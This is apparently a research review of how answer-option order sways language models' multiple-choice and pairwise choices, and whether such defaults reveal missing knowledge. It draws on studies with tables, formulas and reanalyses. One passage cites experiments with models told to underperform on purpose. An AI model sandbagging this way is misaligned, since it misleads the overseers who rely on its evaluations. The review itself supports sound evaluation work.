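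GPT-4 was therefore using the content to rule out some options, and position influenced its choice among the rest. A constant bias toward one position would have this effect when the model only slightly preferred one option to another. The pattern also resembles weak satisficing, in which a person takes the first of several plausible options, and differs from answering "B" regardless of the options.

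A narrow margin does not necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge. One of the sensitive questions asked what most items in retail stores are, even when on sale, and the leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive". A well-informed person could also hesitate between those two.

### Judges and close contests

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explores a similar idea in models that judge other models' answers. It collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 kinds of task, showing the judges each pair of answers in both orders. It also repeated some comparisons in the same order. The capable judges mostly gave the same verdict on these repeats, so chance alone could not explain why verdicts flipped when the order was reversed. The judges flipped more often when the two answers were close in quality, and the length of the answers made little difference.

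This result is often read as showing that hard comparisons produce position bias. The difficulty is in how Shi and colleagues measured quality. They had no outside rating of each answer, so they calculated a model's overall win rate from the judge's own verdicts:

overall win rate = [consistent wins + ½ × (consistent ties + flips)] / number of pairs

The quality gap is the distance of this win rate from 0.5. Each flip counts as half a win, so flips pull the win rate toward 0.5 and shrink the gap. Suppose a judge flips on 60 of 100 pairs and prefers the same model in the other 40. The win rate is (40 + 30)/100 = 0.7, so the quality gap is 0.2, the largest possible with that many flips. With only 10 flips, the gap could reach 0.45. In general, the gap can't exceed half the judge's position consistency. Some of the relationship between small gaps and frequent flips therefore comes from the formula,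 and we can't tell from the published result how much would remain without it.

Shi and colleagues also found more position bias on comparisons where the judges disagreed. Such disagreement is closer to an independent measure of difficulty, although the judge under study adds to it when its verdict flips.

### Taking the evidence away

Labruna and colleagues avoided the problem by making the questions harder themselves. They took 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to go with the right one. In the easiest condition, the models saw the passage, the question and both answers. In the next, the passage was removed. In the last, Gemini 2 supplied two wrong answers unrelated to the topic. As an invented example, suppose the question asked who designed a certain bridge. The models might first see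 the passage and two engineers' names, then the names without the passage, and finally a choice between "a type of cheese" and "the winter of 1820".

Five models answered every question twice, once with the two answers in each order. The table shows their accuracy with the right answer first and then with the right answer second. In the last column neither answer is right, so the figures measure how often the models chose the one the researchers had arbitrarily marked as correct.

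| Model | With passage | Without passage | Both answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% / 84.6% | 66.2% / 28.8% | 64.8% / 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 69.5% / 66.2% | 41.1% / 59.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 61.2% | 61.6% / 26.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 76.2% | 25.6% / 52.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3% / 91.2% | 63.7% / 76.1% | 70.5% / 28.8% |

With the passage, order made a difference of only one or two points for every model except Llama. Without the passage, the differences ranged from 3 to 37 points, and with two wrong answers they ranged from 18 to 54. This is the clearest experimental evidence that position affects a model's choice more when the content of the answers affects it less.

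The middle column is the most relevant to the hypothesis, because the questions still have right answers but the models often don't know them. Without the passage, Gemma's average accuracy fell from about 91% to 68%, but the effect of order grew only from 1.1 to 3.3 points. If we assume that Gemma either knew an answer or guessed, 68% accuracy with two options means that it guessed on about 64% of the questions. Had it always guessed the first option, its accuracy would have fallen by 64 points instead of 3.3 when the right answer moved from first to second. On the same assumption, the net lean toward one position would account for about 25% of Gemini 1.5's guesses, 21% of Phi-4's and 13% of Gemini 2's. These are net figures, so guesses that favored the first position on some questions and the second on others would cancel out.

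When both answers were wrong, Gemma chose the first one 41% of the time and the second 59%. The order of the answers made almost no difference to this split, as Gemma chose the first answer 41.1% of the time when it was the marked one and 41.0% when it was not. Phi-4 chose the first about 71% of the time and the second 29%. Both splits are far from what a fixed default to one position would produce. Content could still have decided many of the choices, because two irrelevant answers may not be equally irrelevant and the models were told to choose the more plausible one if neither seemed right. But position must have decided some of them, since Gemma could only favor the second answer by 18 points if it picked the second position in both orders on at least 18% of the pairs.

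### Unusable replies and "exponential" growth

The other three models are harder to interpret because they often failed to answer "A" or "B". Across all five models, the share of unusable replies rose from 0.2% with the passage to 4.4% without it and 14.3% when both answers were wrong. In that last condition, about 1,900 of Llama's replies in each order were unusable, a quarter of the total.

The results depend on how unusable replies are counted. If the reported accuracies count them as wrong, Llama chose the first answer about 65% of the time in both orders, chose the second 10% or 11% of the time, and gave no usable reply in the remaining quarter. It therefore chose the first answer in 86% of its usable replies. The same calculation gives about 70% for Gemini 1.5 and about 33% for Gemini 2. For all three models, the two orders agree closely, as they should, because the choice of which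 wrong answer to mark "correct" is arbitrary. For Phi-4, they agree only if the accuracies exclude unusable replies, but its share for the first position is roughly 70% whether those replies are excluded or counted as wrong.

Some of the unusable replies may have been sensible. Labruna and colleagues noticed that models often implicitly rejected both answers when neither was convincing, and they suggest adding a "neither" option in future tests. A model that objects to two absurd answers is responding to their content. An overseer looking for signs that a model has no basis for an answer may have learned more from its refusal to pick than from the position of the answer it picked.

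Labruna and colleagues describe position bias as growing exponentially with uncertainty. Averaged over the five models, the absolute difference between the two accuracies was 3.1 points with the passage, 15.1 without it and 35.1 with two wrong answers. It grew by a factor of 4.9 at the first step and 2.3 at the second, whereas exponential growth would give the same factor for equal steps. But the three conditions are only ranked from low to high uncertainty, so there is no reason to think the steps were equal, and almost any three rising values can fit an exponential curve if the spacing between them is chosen freely.

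The steps also changed different things. Removing the passage shortened the prompt considerably, and that step also changed the instructions from choosing the correct answer to choosing the one that seemed most correct. The next step kept those instructions and replaced the answers. The last condition is also not hard in the usual sense, because even a perfect model would have no right answer to find. It shows how a model responds when an item gives it no good reason to prefer an option, and the model may respond differently when there is a reason it doesn't know.

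### Which position gains

The bias changed direction as the content weakened. Without the passage, Phi-4 favored the second position by 12 points, but with two wrong answers it favored the first by 42. Gemma moved the other way, from favoring the first by 3 points to favoring the second by 18. A constant bias would not have reversed, so the kind of options must have changed the bias itself.

The models Yin and colleagues tested tended to favor the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. Gemma's shift fits that pattern, but Phi-4's contradicts it. Llama and Gemini 1.5 favored the first position throughout.

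Labruna and colleagues also used two sets of subjective comparisons. In 14,346 pairs from WebGPT, a collection of long answers to open questions, the better answer was the one people had rated higher. In 807 pairs from Winning Arguments, the better reply was the one that had persuaded someone on an internet forum to change their mind. They left out the original post, so the models had to compare two replies without knowing what they were replying to.

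On WebGPT, four models picked the preferred answer more often when it came first, by 17 to 47 percentage points, and Gemini 2 picked it slightly more often when it came second. On Winning Arguments, all five models picked the persuasive reply more often when it came second, by 30 to 64 points. Phi-4 picked it 17.8% of the time when it came first and 82.0% when it came second. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online debates that a later argument often rebuts an earlier one.

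If that explanation is right, the models were using a cue that could be useful in real discussions, and the bias came from the kind of text as well as its difficulty. Comparing WebGPT with the Italian questions without passages supports this. Gemma's average accuracy was similar on the two (65% and 68%), but order made a difference of 17 points on WebGPT and 3 on the Italian questions, so the error rate alone was a poor guide to how much position mattered.

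WebGPT could also provide the independent measure that Shi and colleagues lacked, because people scored each answer. Labruna and colleagues used the scores only to identify the better answer and exclude ties. Sorting the pairs by the gap between their scores would show whether flips become more common as the gap narrows.

### Wrong answers spread over ten letters

Cacioli's experiments with models told to underperform included a comparison test in which the models tried to answer correctly. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 2,000 ten-option questions drawn equally from physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question came in a new conversation. The models always gave their most probable answer, so even a slight preference for one letter would have decided the answer whenever nothing else did.

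The test was hard for the models. Llama-3-8B got 38.4% right. If it knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, with one guess in ten correct, it guessed on about 1,370 questions (68%). If it had picked the same letter for every guess, that letter would have made up about 72% of its answers, including the ones it knew. It chose B, its most common letter, for 14.4% of its answers, compared with the 10% each letter would get in an even spread.

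We can turn this into a rough limit on the number of defaults. Let d be the share of all answers that are defaults to one letter, and suppose that the other answers are spread evenly over the ten letters. The favorite letter then receives all the defaults and a tenth of everything else:

d + (1 − d)/10 = 0.144, so d = 0.044/0.9 ≈ 0.049

At most 98 of the 2,000 answers, or about 5%, would then be defaults to a single letter. That is about one in fourteen of the questions on which the model was guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, which got 40.8% right and gave its most frequent letter 15.1% of the time, d is 5.7%.

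The limit assumes that the other answers were evenly spread, and they weren't quite. An even spread would have given a response-position entropy of about 0.996, but the actual value was 0.971. If the model would otherwise have answered B only 5% of the time, perhaps because few right answers were in that position, defaults could make up almost 10% of all answers. They can't exceed 14.4% under any assumption, because only 14.4% of all answers were B.

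This calculation could miss a more scattered habit. If Llama-3-8B defaulted to B in law and to G in physics, neither letter would stand out much in the total. The model might also lean slightly toward several early letters. One sign of this is that its accuracy fell by about 2.8 percentage points for each place the right answer moved down the list. From A to J, that adds up to roughly 25 points, compared with about 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. The questions themselves may explain part of the slope, because different questions had their right answers in different places. But position can matter a good deal even when no single letter dominates. Zheng and colleagues' llama-30B also had both high entropy and large differences in accuracy.

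### What the models did without a question

Cacioli also ran four prompts without a usable question, each on 200 items. In the two prompts without options, both models always gave the same letter, E in one prompt and I in the other. On ordinary questions, one model favored B and the other favored C, so even defaults this strong hardly showed in their exam answers.

The other two prompts included real options, one with an instruction to pick any of them and the other with a nonsense question above them. The entropy of the models' answers was between 0.907 and 0.960, so most of the concentration disappeared when options were present, even though nothing identified the right one.

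Answers that are "nearly even" could still include some defaults. An entropy of 0.907 could come from one letter taking 34% of the answers, with the rest split equally among the other nine. By the same formula as before, up to 27% of the answers could then be defaults to that letter. An entropy of 0.960 would allow about 17%. The ordinary questions gave 0.971 and 0.983, so answers were somewhat more concentrated when the question was nonsense. A sample of 200 answers lowers the entropy by only about 0.01 on average, which accounts for some of the difference but probably not all of it.

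These results count against the strong form of the hypothesis, that a model falls back on a fixed position when it lacks the knowledge to answer. They also contradict, at least for these two models, He and colleagues' assumption that a model which guesses will show position bias. An exam question beyond a model's competence still has a topic and a list of options, unlike a prompt with no content. The model will rate some options as more plausible than others, perhaps because it has learned something false or because one option has more familiar wording, so the content margin can still be wide.

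The weaker form of the hypothesis, that position may influence the choice slightly more on hard questions than on easy ones, remains plausible. The small drop in entropy suggests this, and Labruna and colleagues' experiment shows it more directly. Cacioli's figures for the ordinary test combine easy and hard questions, so they put an upper limit on the number of single-letter defaults but don't show whether those defaults occur mostly on hard questions.

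### Very weak models

Some models do put nearly everything on one position. Silveira, Lima and colleagues, in *Small vs. Large Language Models*, tested eleven open models on Brazilian university entrance exams in Portuguese, after removing the questions that needed pictures. They shuffled the options once and measured how far each model's choices were from an even spread:

bias = ½ × (|p₁ − 1/k| + … + |p_k − 1/k|) / (1 − 1/k)

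Here pᵢ is the share of choices at position i and k is the number of options. The score ranges from 0, when choices are spread evenly, to 1, when the model always chooses the same position. If the model favors one position and chooses the others equally often, the score equals d in the calculation above.

| Model | Accuracy with shuffled options | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 22.1% | 0.998 |
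| Samba 1.1B | 20.9% | 0.968 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 20.7% | 0.510 |
| Tucano 2B | 19.2% | 0.507 |
| Bode 7B | 27.5% | 0.437 |
| Sabiá 7B | 50.8% | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 Storm 8B | 69.5% | 0.314 |

The first two models in the table chose the same answer position almost every time. The next two were about as inaccurate but had bias scores of only about 0.5, so a model that scores near chance doesn't necessarily choose the same position every time. Sabiá was less biased than the Llama model, even though it got many more questions wrong.

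But that last comparison may be misleading. If the right answers were spread evenly across positions, a model with 69.5% accuracy could score at most 0.305, and only if all its errors fell on the same position. The reported 0.314 is slightly above this limit, so uneven placement of the right answers, or replies without a usable choice, must have raised the score.

The collapse in the smallest models may also have more to do with the format than with the subject matter. When Silveira and colleagues showed the options one at a time and asked the model to rate each of them, Tucano's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 33.3% and TinyLlama's from 21.0% to 26.6%. These models could apparently judge some of the options but couldn't use that judgment when choosing from a list. Their default answers showed the limit of what they could do in that format, but they could answer some of the questions beyond that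 limit when the format changed.

### Difficulty measured separately

To show that defaults concentrate on hard items, a study has to compare items within one model and measure their difficulty independently of that model's answers. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, came close to doing this. They used 451 unpublished three-option questions from a Dutch university's biopsychology exams and knew what share of students had chosen each option. Four models answered every question in all six possible orders. The table shows how often each model changed its choice at least once across the six orders.

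| Model | Accuracy | Choice changed: questions answered correctly | Choice changed: questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 89.8% | 6% | 44% |
| Yi 34B | 84.3% | 43% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 25% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8% | 37% | 78% |

Every model changed its choice far more often on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. But Yi changed its choice more often than Llama 3 8B in both groups, even though Yi was more accurate. Differences in how sensitive models are to order can therefore outweigh differences in ability.

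The split into right and wrong depends partly on the flips. Zotos and colleagues averaged each option's probability over the six orders and counted the option with the highest average as the model's answer, so a question on which the model's choice changed with the order was more likely to be counted as wrong. Still, many wrong answers were stable. Llama 3 8B chose the same wrong option in all six orders on 32% of the questions it missed, whereas random guessing would produce the same option, right or wrong, in all six orders less than 1% of the time.

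The students' results measure difficulty independently of the models, and by that measure the relationship was weak. For Mistral, the rank correlation between the share of students who chose the right answer and the share of orders in which the model chose it was 0.25. The correlations for the other models were also below 0.5.

A follow-up, *Are You Doubtful?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024), used nine models to predict the proportion of students, from 0 to 1, who would answer each question correctly on three exams. Predicting the average for every question gave a typical error of 0.167 on the biopsychology exam. Adding the models' results under different answer orders reduced the error to 0.154. On an English reading exam, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.179, and on an American medical licensing exam it rose from 0.311 to 0.316. The probabilities of the answer letters predicted difficulty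 better on all three exams.

Even these modest results overstate what order effects contribute, because the order measure also reflects whether the model was right. It was the share of orders in which a model chose the *right* answer, so a model that always chose the same wrong option scored zero, just like one that was thoroughly confused. The weak relationship with student results isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, because we would expect it if people and models find different questions hard, as Kordi and colleagues found. Neither study reports whether the changed answers stayed at the same position, which would distinguish defaults from ordinary instability.

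The method of *Every Wrong Answer Counts* also can't show whether position-driven answers concentrate on hard questions, because it assumes that a language model's preference for each position is the same on easy and hard questions.

Much of the data for a direct test already exists. Cacioli published all the individual answers, including both models' ordinary answers to the same 2,000 questions. A researcher could rank the questions by how many other models get them wrong, then compare how often each Llama model gives its favorite letter on the hardest third and on the rest. If the 98 possible defaults of Llama-3-8B were all in the hardest third, the model would answer B on about 23% of the questions there and 10% elsewhere. That third has about 670 questions, which gives a margin of error of around three points, so a difference of that size would be easy to see.

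## Does the pattern survive in stronger models and in models that reason first?

Stronger models change their answers less often when the order of the options changes, and reasoning before answering usually reduces the effect further. But these models get so few ordinary exam questions wrong that it is hard to tell what they do when they fail. On tasks that are still difficult for them, order continues to affect their choices, sometimes even when they can explain what is wrong with the option they should reject.

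### Why accurate models flip less

Li and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU, first asking for an immediate answer and then adding "Let's think step by step". For six of the models, the table shows how much accuracy differs between the best and worst positions for the right answer.

| Model | Gap when answering at once (points) | Gap when reasoning first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
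| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap in six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 also showed less bias in its thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning. Li and colleagues describe such models as nearly immune to position bias.

The low figures don't hold in every language. The models also answered translated questions without a thinking mode but with the same instruction to reason. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4's never exceeded 3.4 in any language tested. Translation keeps the subject matter the same, so these results suggest that a model can lose stability when the wording becomes harder for it. They could also reflect problems with how it formats its replies.

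Part of the link between accuracy and stability is simple arithmetic. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show each question with K options in all K rotations. If a model's chosen option changes, at least one of its K answers must be wrong, so

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

A model with 99% accuracy on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 4% of them. Across 41 open models and 12 tests, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, and the relationship also held where this limit had no effect. Flips were concentrated on questions whose top two options had similar probabilities, even among questions that a model got wrong in every order. This supports the idea that order matters most when the content margin is narrow.

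Fewer flips don't imply a weaker lean. Ok and colleagues prove that the overall unevenness of a model's answers over the letters, measured as a standard deviation, equals its flip rate times its lean, which is the unevenness on the questions that flip. With invented numbers, a model that flips on 40% of questions with a lean of 0.01 and a model that flips on 2% with a lean of 0.20 both have an overall unevenness of 0.004. In the 41 models, accuracy was only weakly related to the lean.

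A near-perfect score can therefore hide the behavior the hypothesis is about. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four models on five MMLU subjects with the answer options in every possible order, and could detect position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Tamba concludes that the lack of detectable bias in leading models on MMLU means "not measurable, not unbiased".

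### Does more thinking bring more bias?

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) examines thirteen configurations of models that reason first and reports that position bias tends to rise with the length of the reasoning. The partial correlations between length and bias, controlling for accuracy, range from 0.11 to 0.41. Squaring these shows that length accounts for between 1% and 17% of the variation in bias that accuracy doesn't explain.

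DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had a bias score of 0.019 overall but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. If the overall score is an average over the same questions, that quarter accounted for more than 90% of the total, and the other three quarters averaged less than 0.002.

The result would support the hypothesis if longer reasoning indicated a harder question. That is plausible, since Ariel and colleagues found that models wrote more on harder questions even when asked only for the answer. But the reasoning might also create the bias by giving the model more chances to reason toward a favored option. In that case, a tighter limit on reasoning could help, but it could make the answers worse if difficulty causes both the long reasoning and the bias.

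Controlling for accuracy doesn't settle this, because accuracy is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A model may answer each of two questions correctly in one of four rotations, the first because it always picks B and the second because it usually follows a false belief. The accuracy is the same, but the amount of position bias is very different. Position bias also affects accuracy, since a model that always picks B is right in exactly one rotation, so controlling for accuracy can distort the relationship between bias and length.

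Controlling for accuracy may also remove little of the variation in reasoning length. On three tests of social bias, *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found correlations between −0.15 and −0.23 between the length of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answer. Even at the strongest correlation, correctness accounted for only about 5% of the variation in length, though the figure may differ on exam questions.

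*More Thinking, More Bias* also interrupted the reasoning at different points. The rate of shifts toward the favored position rose from 16% to 32% as the interruptions came later. This is better evidence that reasoning contributes to the bias, because the researchers intervened instead of only measuring how long the models reasoned. But reasoning can be interrupted after several thousand tokens only if it lasts that long. Unless the early and late interruptions come from the same questions, the late ones will include more questions that are hard for the model.

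### What else could make reasoning longer

A model can also reason at length because its first guess was wrong. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they receive a problem, and tend to reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with it. If position influenced that guess, questions with long reasoning would show more position bias even if they were within the model's competence. The model might find the right answer in a few steps, then spend the rest of its reasoning going back and forth between that answer and the first guess.

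Another kind of bias has the opposite relationship with length. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies how models' values distort their numerical estimates. In most of the models, longer reasoning went with less bias, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed this pattern on eight of nine questions. Here too, length was partly a response to what the model had already worked out. Most models reasoned longer and made more estimates when their first estimate fell on the disfavored side of a threshold.

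A researcher can separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty by keeping the questions fixed and changing how much the model reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did this for cognitive biases familiar from psychology. It set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, sampled each combination ten times, and checked how many tokens the models used. None of the models became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. The same design would be a good test of position bias.

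### Reasoning about a choice with no right answer

Written reasoning doesn't necessarily weaken a model's lean toward a position, and it may change which position the model leans toward. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between investments. One option might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The second has a higher expected return but more risk, so the choice depends on how much risk the investor will accept.

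In the main experiments, twelve models answered with a single token. They almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both return and risk, but changing an option's position could change the value a model attached to it. This instability affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent, which is what a constant bias toward one position would produce.

In another test of four small models, having the models write out their reasoning before answering increased their position bias or reversed its direction. An answer given after reasoning follows different text from an immediate answer, so the two can have different biases. So an evaluator who finds that a model favors the first option when it answers immediately can't assume it still does after reasoning.

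This is evidence that reasoning is not a general cure for position bias. It is weaker evidence about competence, because neither investment is the right answer when the instructions don't specify a level of risk. A model that is nearly indifferent between them may understand both well.

### Two exams that leave few failures

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any position bias in three leading models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tested them on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each prompt began with three solved examples in which the right answer was always B. When the right answer to the new question was not B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

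The models' accuracy was also 1 to 10 points higher in this condition than in the control. When the right answer was at B, accuracy was up to 7 points lower. A pull toward B would have had the opposite effects. But when Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time.

The small number of errors limits what the test can show about failures. The models answered 86% to 92% of the same questions correctly when asked without examples. At a similar error rate, each would make about ten mistakes and choose B in two or three of them by chance. The 95% confidence interval for 2 choices in 100 extends to about 7, which would be most of a model's mistakes. The result rules out a strong tendency to choose B across all the questions, but not one limited to the few that a model couldn't answer. The prompts also included solved examples,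 so the test measures copying from the prompt rather than a model's own tendency to choose a particular answer.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tests eight reasoning models on 1,037 five-option questions from older law school admission tests, with the options in their original order and shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored about 57% and 63%, and shuffling changed whether they answered correctly on 30% and 25% of the questions, respectively.

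When the answer options were shuffled, one small model gained 158 right answers and lost 150, and the other gained 129 and lost 130. The study takes this near balance as a sign that the changes were random and not driven by position. But a model that always answered "B" would show the same balance, because shuffling moves about as many right answers to B as away from it.

Other results in the study make a better case for randomness. No model's choices differed significantly from an even spread over the letters. With 1,037 answers, the test would usually have detected a small model that defaulted to one letter on more than about 5% of them, if its other answers were evenly spread. The small models also changed their answers without any shuffling. When they answered every question five times with the options in the same order, one model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the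 questions, and the other on only 45%. Much of the change after shuffling could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

GPT-5 made only 12 mistakes in the original order, so its letter counts show almost nothing. Even if all 12 answers had been "A", the share of A would have risen by only about one percentage point. After shuffling, two of the 12 became right. About 2.4 should have become right by chance if GPT-5 had been guessing or defaulting on all 12, and none if it held a firm false belief on each. Two corrections are too few to distinguish guesses from a mixture of false beliefs and ordinary slips.

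When the answer options stayed in the same order, leading models usually repeated the same wrong answer in all five runs, which either a false belief or a default could explain. A useful test would record which option the model chose in each order and include enough questions for the model to get hundreds wrong.

### Judging research designs

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested strong models on a task they still often fail. They took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and had a language model add one methodological flaw to a copy of each. For example, the altered design might give one method more tuning than its rival. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words, and the edit changed only 2% of the text. Models that reason before answering were then asked to choose the sounder design in 1,858 pairs, and they saw each pair in both orders.

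The strongest models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose the original in both orders on about 78% to 79% of the pairs. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those. Order changed these models' choice on about one pair in six. When a model was right in only one order, the original often came first in that order.

Ebadian and colleagues then checked whether the models were right for the right reason. For every pair that a model got right in only one order, another model compared the explanation for the right choice with a hidden description of the flaw.

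| Model | Pairs right in only one order | Share of those in which the explanation identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 871 (47%) | 92% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 563 (30%) | 76% |
| Opus 4.7 | 435 (23%) | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 (14%) | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 (14%) | 86% |

An explanation counted only if it named the altered part of the design and correctly said why it was a problem. By that standard, Opus 4.6 could usually explain the flaw in pairs where its choice changed with the order of the designs. Its choice of the first design therefore didn't come from having nothing to say about the content.

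The explanations may make the models look better than they are. The two designs differ in only one place, so a model that leaned toward the design shown first would naturally use that difference to justify its choice. In one example, a model criticized a design for leaving failures out of a calculation, then praised the same choice when the order was reversed. A model that gives the correct argument in one order may not have relied on it, and may not give it enough weight in the other order.

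Even so, in many of these order flips, Opus 4.6 seems to have had relevant knowledge but weighed it inconsistently, so the order decided its answer. It was right in both orders on 43% of the pairs and wrong in both on about 10%, whereas random guessing would give 25% for each. Such a flip gives an overseer good reason to distrust the verdict, but not to conclude that the model lacked the knowledge to reach a better one.

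Even when a model chose correctly in both orders, several models reasoned longer and stated lower confidence when the original came second. The effect was strongest in the Opus models and was also visible in GPT-5.5. Some models reasoned longer on pairs where their stated confidence stayed the same, so the extra reasoning can't fully explain the drop in confidence.

This result matters for interpreting *More Thinking, More Bias*. Swapping the order of the two designs changed the length of the model's reasoning, even though they were equally hard to tell apart in either order and the model reached the same answer. Reasoning length therefore depends on more than an item's difficulty. If a model has to reason longer to choose an option in a position it disfavors, position bias can cause long reasoning as well as result from it.

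When Ebadian and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort on 1,000 of the pairs, every model became more likely to be right in both orders, although the gains shrank at higher settings. We would expect the opposite if more reasoning mainly added position bias. Long reasoning can still be a sign of trouble when a model chooses how long to reason, even though requiring more reasoning improves its answers on average. The improvement could have come partly from fewer stable errors, so it doesn't prove that order flips became rarer.

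### The failures that remain

*Tampered ML* measures more sensitivity to order than ordinary comparisons would show, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders. This left harder pairs and ones on which some of those models had flipped, which makes the test more informative about failures.

Some apparent failures may come from faulty questions. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed a sample of the pairs and judged whether the planted flaw made the design worse. They confirmed the flaw in 93% of pairs that at least two of three strong models had solved in both orders, but in only 66% of pairs that none of the three had solved. When the supposed flaw is a reasonable alternative, a model may have no good reason to prefer either design. As models improve, such pairs can make up more of their remaining mistakes, and if a model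 answers them by position, that would reveal little about its competence.

Other tests suggest that recent models still favor certain answer positions. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, shuffled the options and found that order could still affect leading models, though it tended to hurt smaller models' scores more. On one small test, M-ARC, reordering the options changed Grok 4's score more than repeating the questions in the same order did. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options from 400 legal questions without the questions. The models favored the last option, and this depended more on its position than on its letter. Neither result shows that a model falls back on the same preference when it can't answer a complete question.

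Models make enough mistakes on Ebadian and colleagues' test to examine this. Other models' failures could measure difficulty, as with Cacioli's data. If the hypothesis is right, a model should pick the same position in both orders of the two designs most often on the hardest pairs. But such choices might instead be most common on moderately hard pairs, where the evidence seems balanced, and rarer on the hardest pairs because the model consistently prefers the flawed design. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often mistook extra detail or conventional practice for sound method, and a model can make that kind of error whichever design comes first.

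## When defaults mislead: false alarms and misses

An overseer who treats default answers as a sign of incompetence can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the model defaults on a question it could have answered, and a miss occurs when it fails a question without defaulting. False alarms are easiest to study when an evaluator gives a model a new option to fall back on.

### Adding "Unknown" to the options

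In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models the same questions with and without "Unknown" as an extra option. Two of the tests, FLD and FOLIO, give a model some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. The others are exams with four options per question. "Unknown" was never the right answer in this comparison. The table shows some results for two of the models.

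| Model and test | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" when offered | Estimated share of guesses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD (true/false) | 78.4% | 42.4% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO (true/false) | 87.0% | 19.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LogiQA (four options) | 73.4% | 3.6% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD (true/false) | 61.9% | 69.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO (true/false) | 84.2% | 22.2% | 32% |
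| GPT-5.4-nano, LogiQA (four options) | 50.6% | 5.6% | 66% |

DeepSeek had scored 78.4% on FLD and 73.4% on LogiQA, both tests of logic, but it chose "Unknown" on 42.4% of the FLD questions and only 3.6% of the LogiQA questions. An overseer who looked only at the "Unknown" answers would think FLD was much harder for the model than LogiQA.

The two scores look more alike than they are, because blind guessing earns 50% on FLD and 25% on LogiQA. The last column of the table allows for this. It assumes that a model either knew an answer or guessed at random among the n options, so that

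share guessed = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 1/n)

By this estimate, the models had been guessing on the true/false tests slightly more often than they chose "Unknown". On LogiQA, they had apparently guessed on a third to two thirds of the questions but hardly ever chose "Unknown". The LogiQA estimate is too high if many of the wrong answers came from false beliefs. Even so, the models' rare use of "Unknown" on LogiQA looks like a large number of misses, and their frequent use of it on FLD looks less excessive than the score of 78.4% suggests.

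### How many of the answers were false alarms

Although the rates are similar, the models may have chosen "Unknown" on the wrong questions. To check, Ling and colleagues repeated the true/false questions that the models had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right. By the same formula, they guessed on about 68% and knew the other 32%, so about a third of the "Unknown" answers were false alarms. The share of false alarms would be higher if the models held false beliefs about some of the questions, because these would have lowered their accuracy.

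Accuracy on the repeated questions ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across models and tests, which implies that the models knew between 5% and 67% of the answers. GPT-5.4-nano scored lowest, on FLD. It had chosen "Unknown" on more than two thirds of that test, and in nearly all of those cases it did not know the answer.

Ling and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning supported the right answer. When a model chose "Unknown", a separate classifier judged that its reasoning supported the right answer 40.6% of the time and the wrong one 37.4% of the time. These rates are too close to show that the models had usually worked out the answer before choosing "Unknown".

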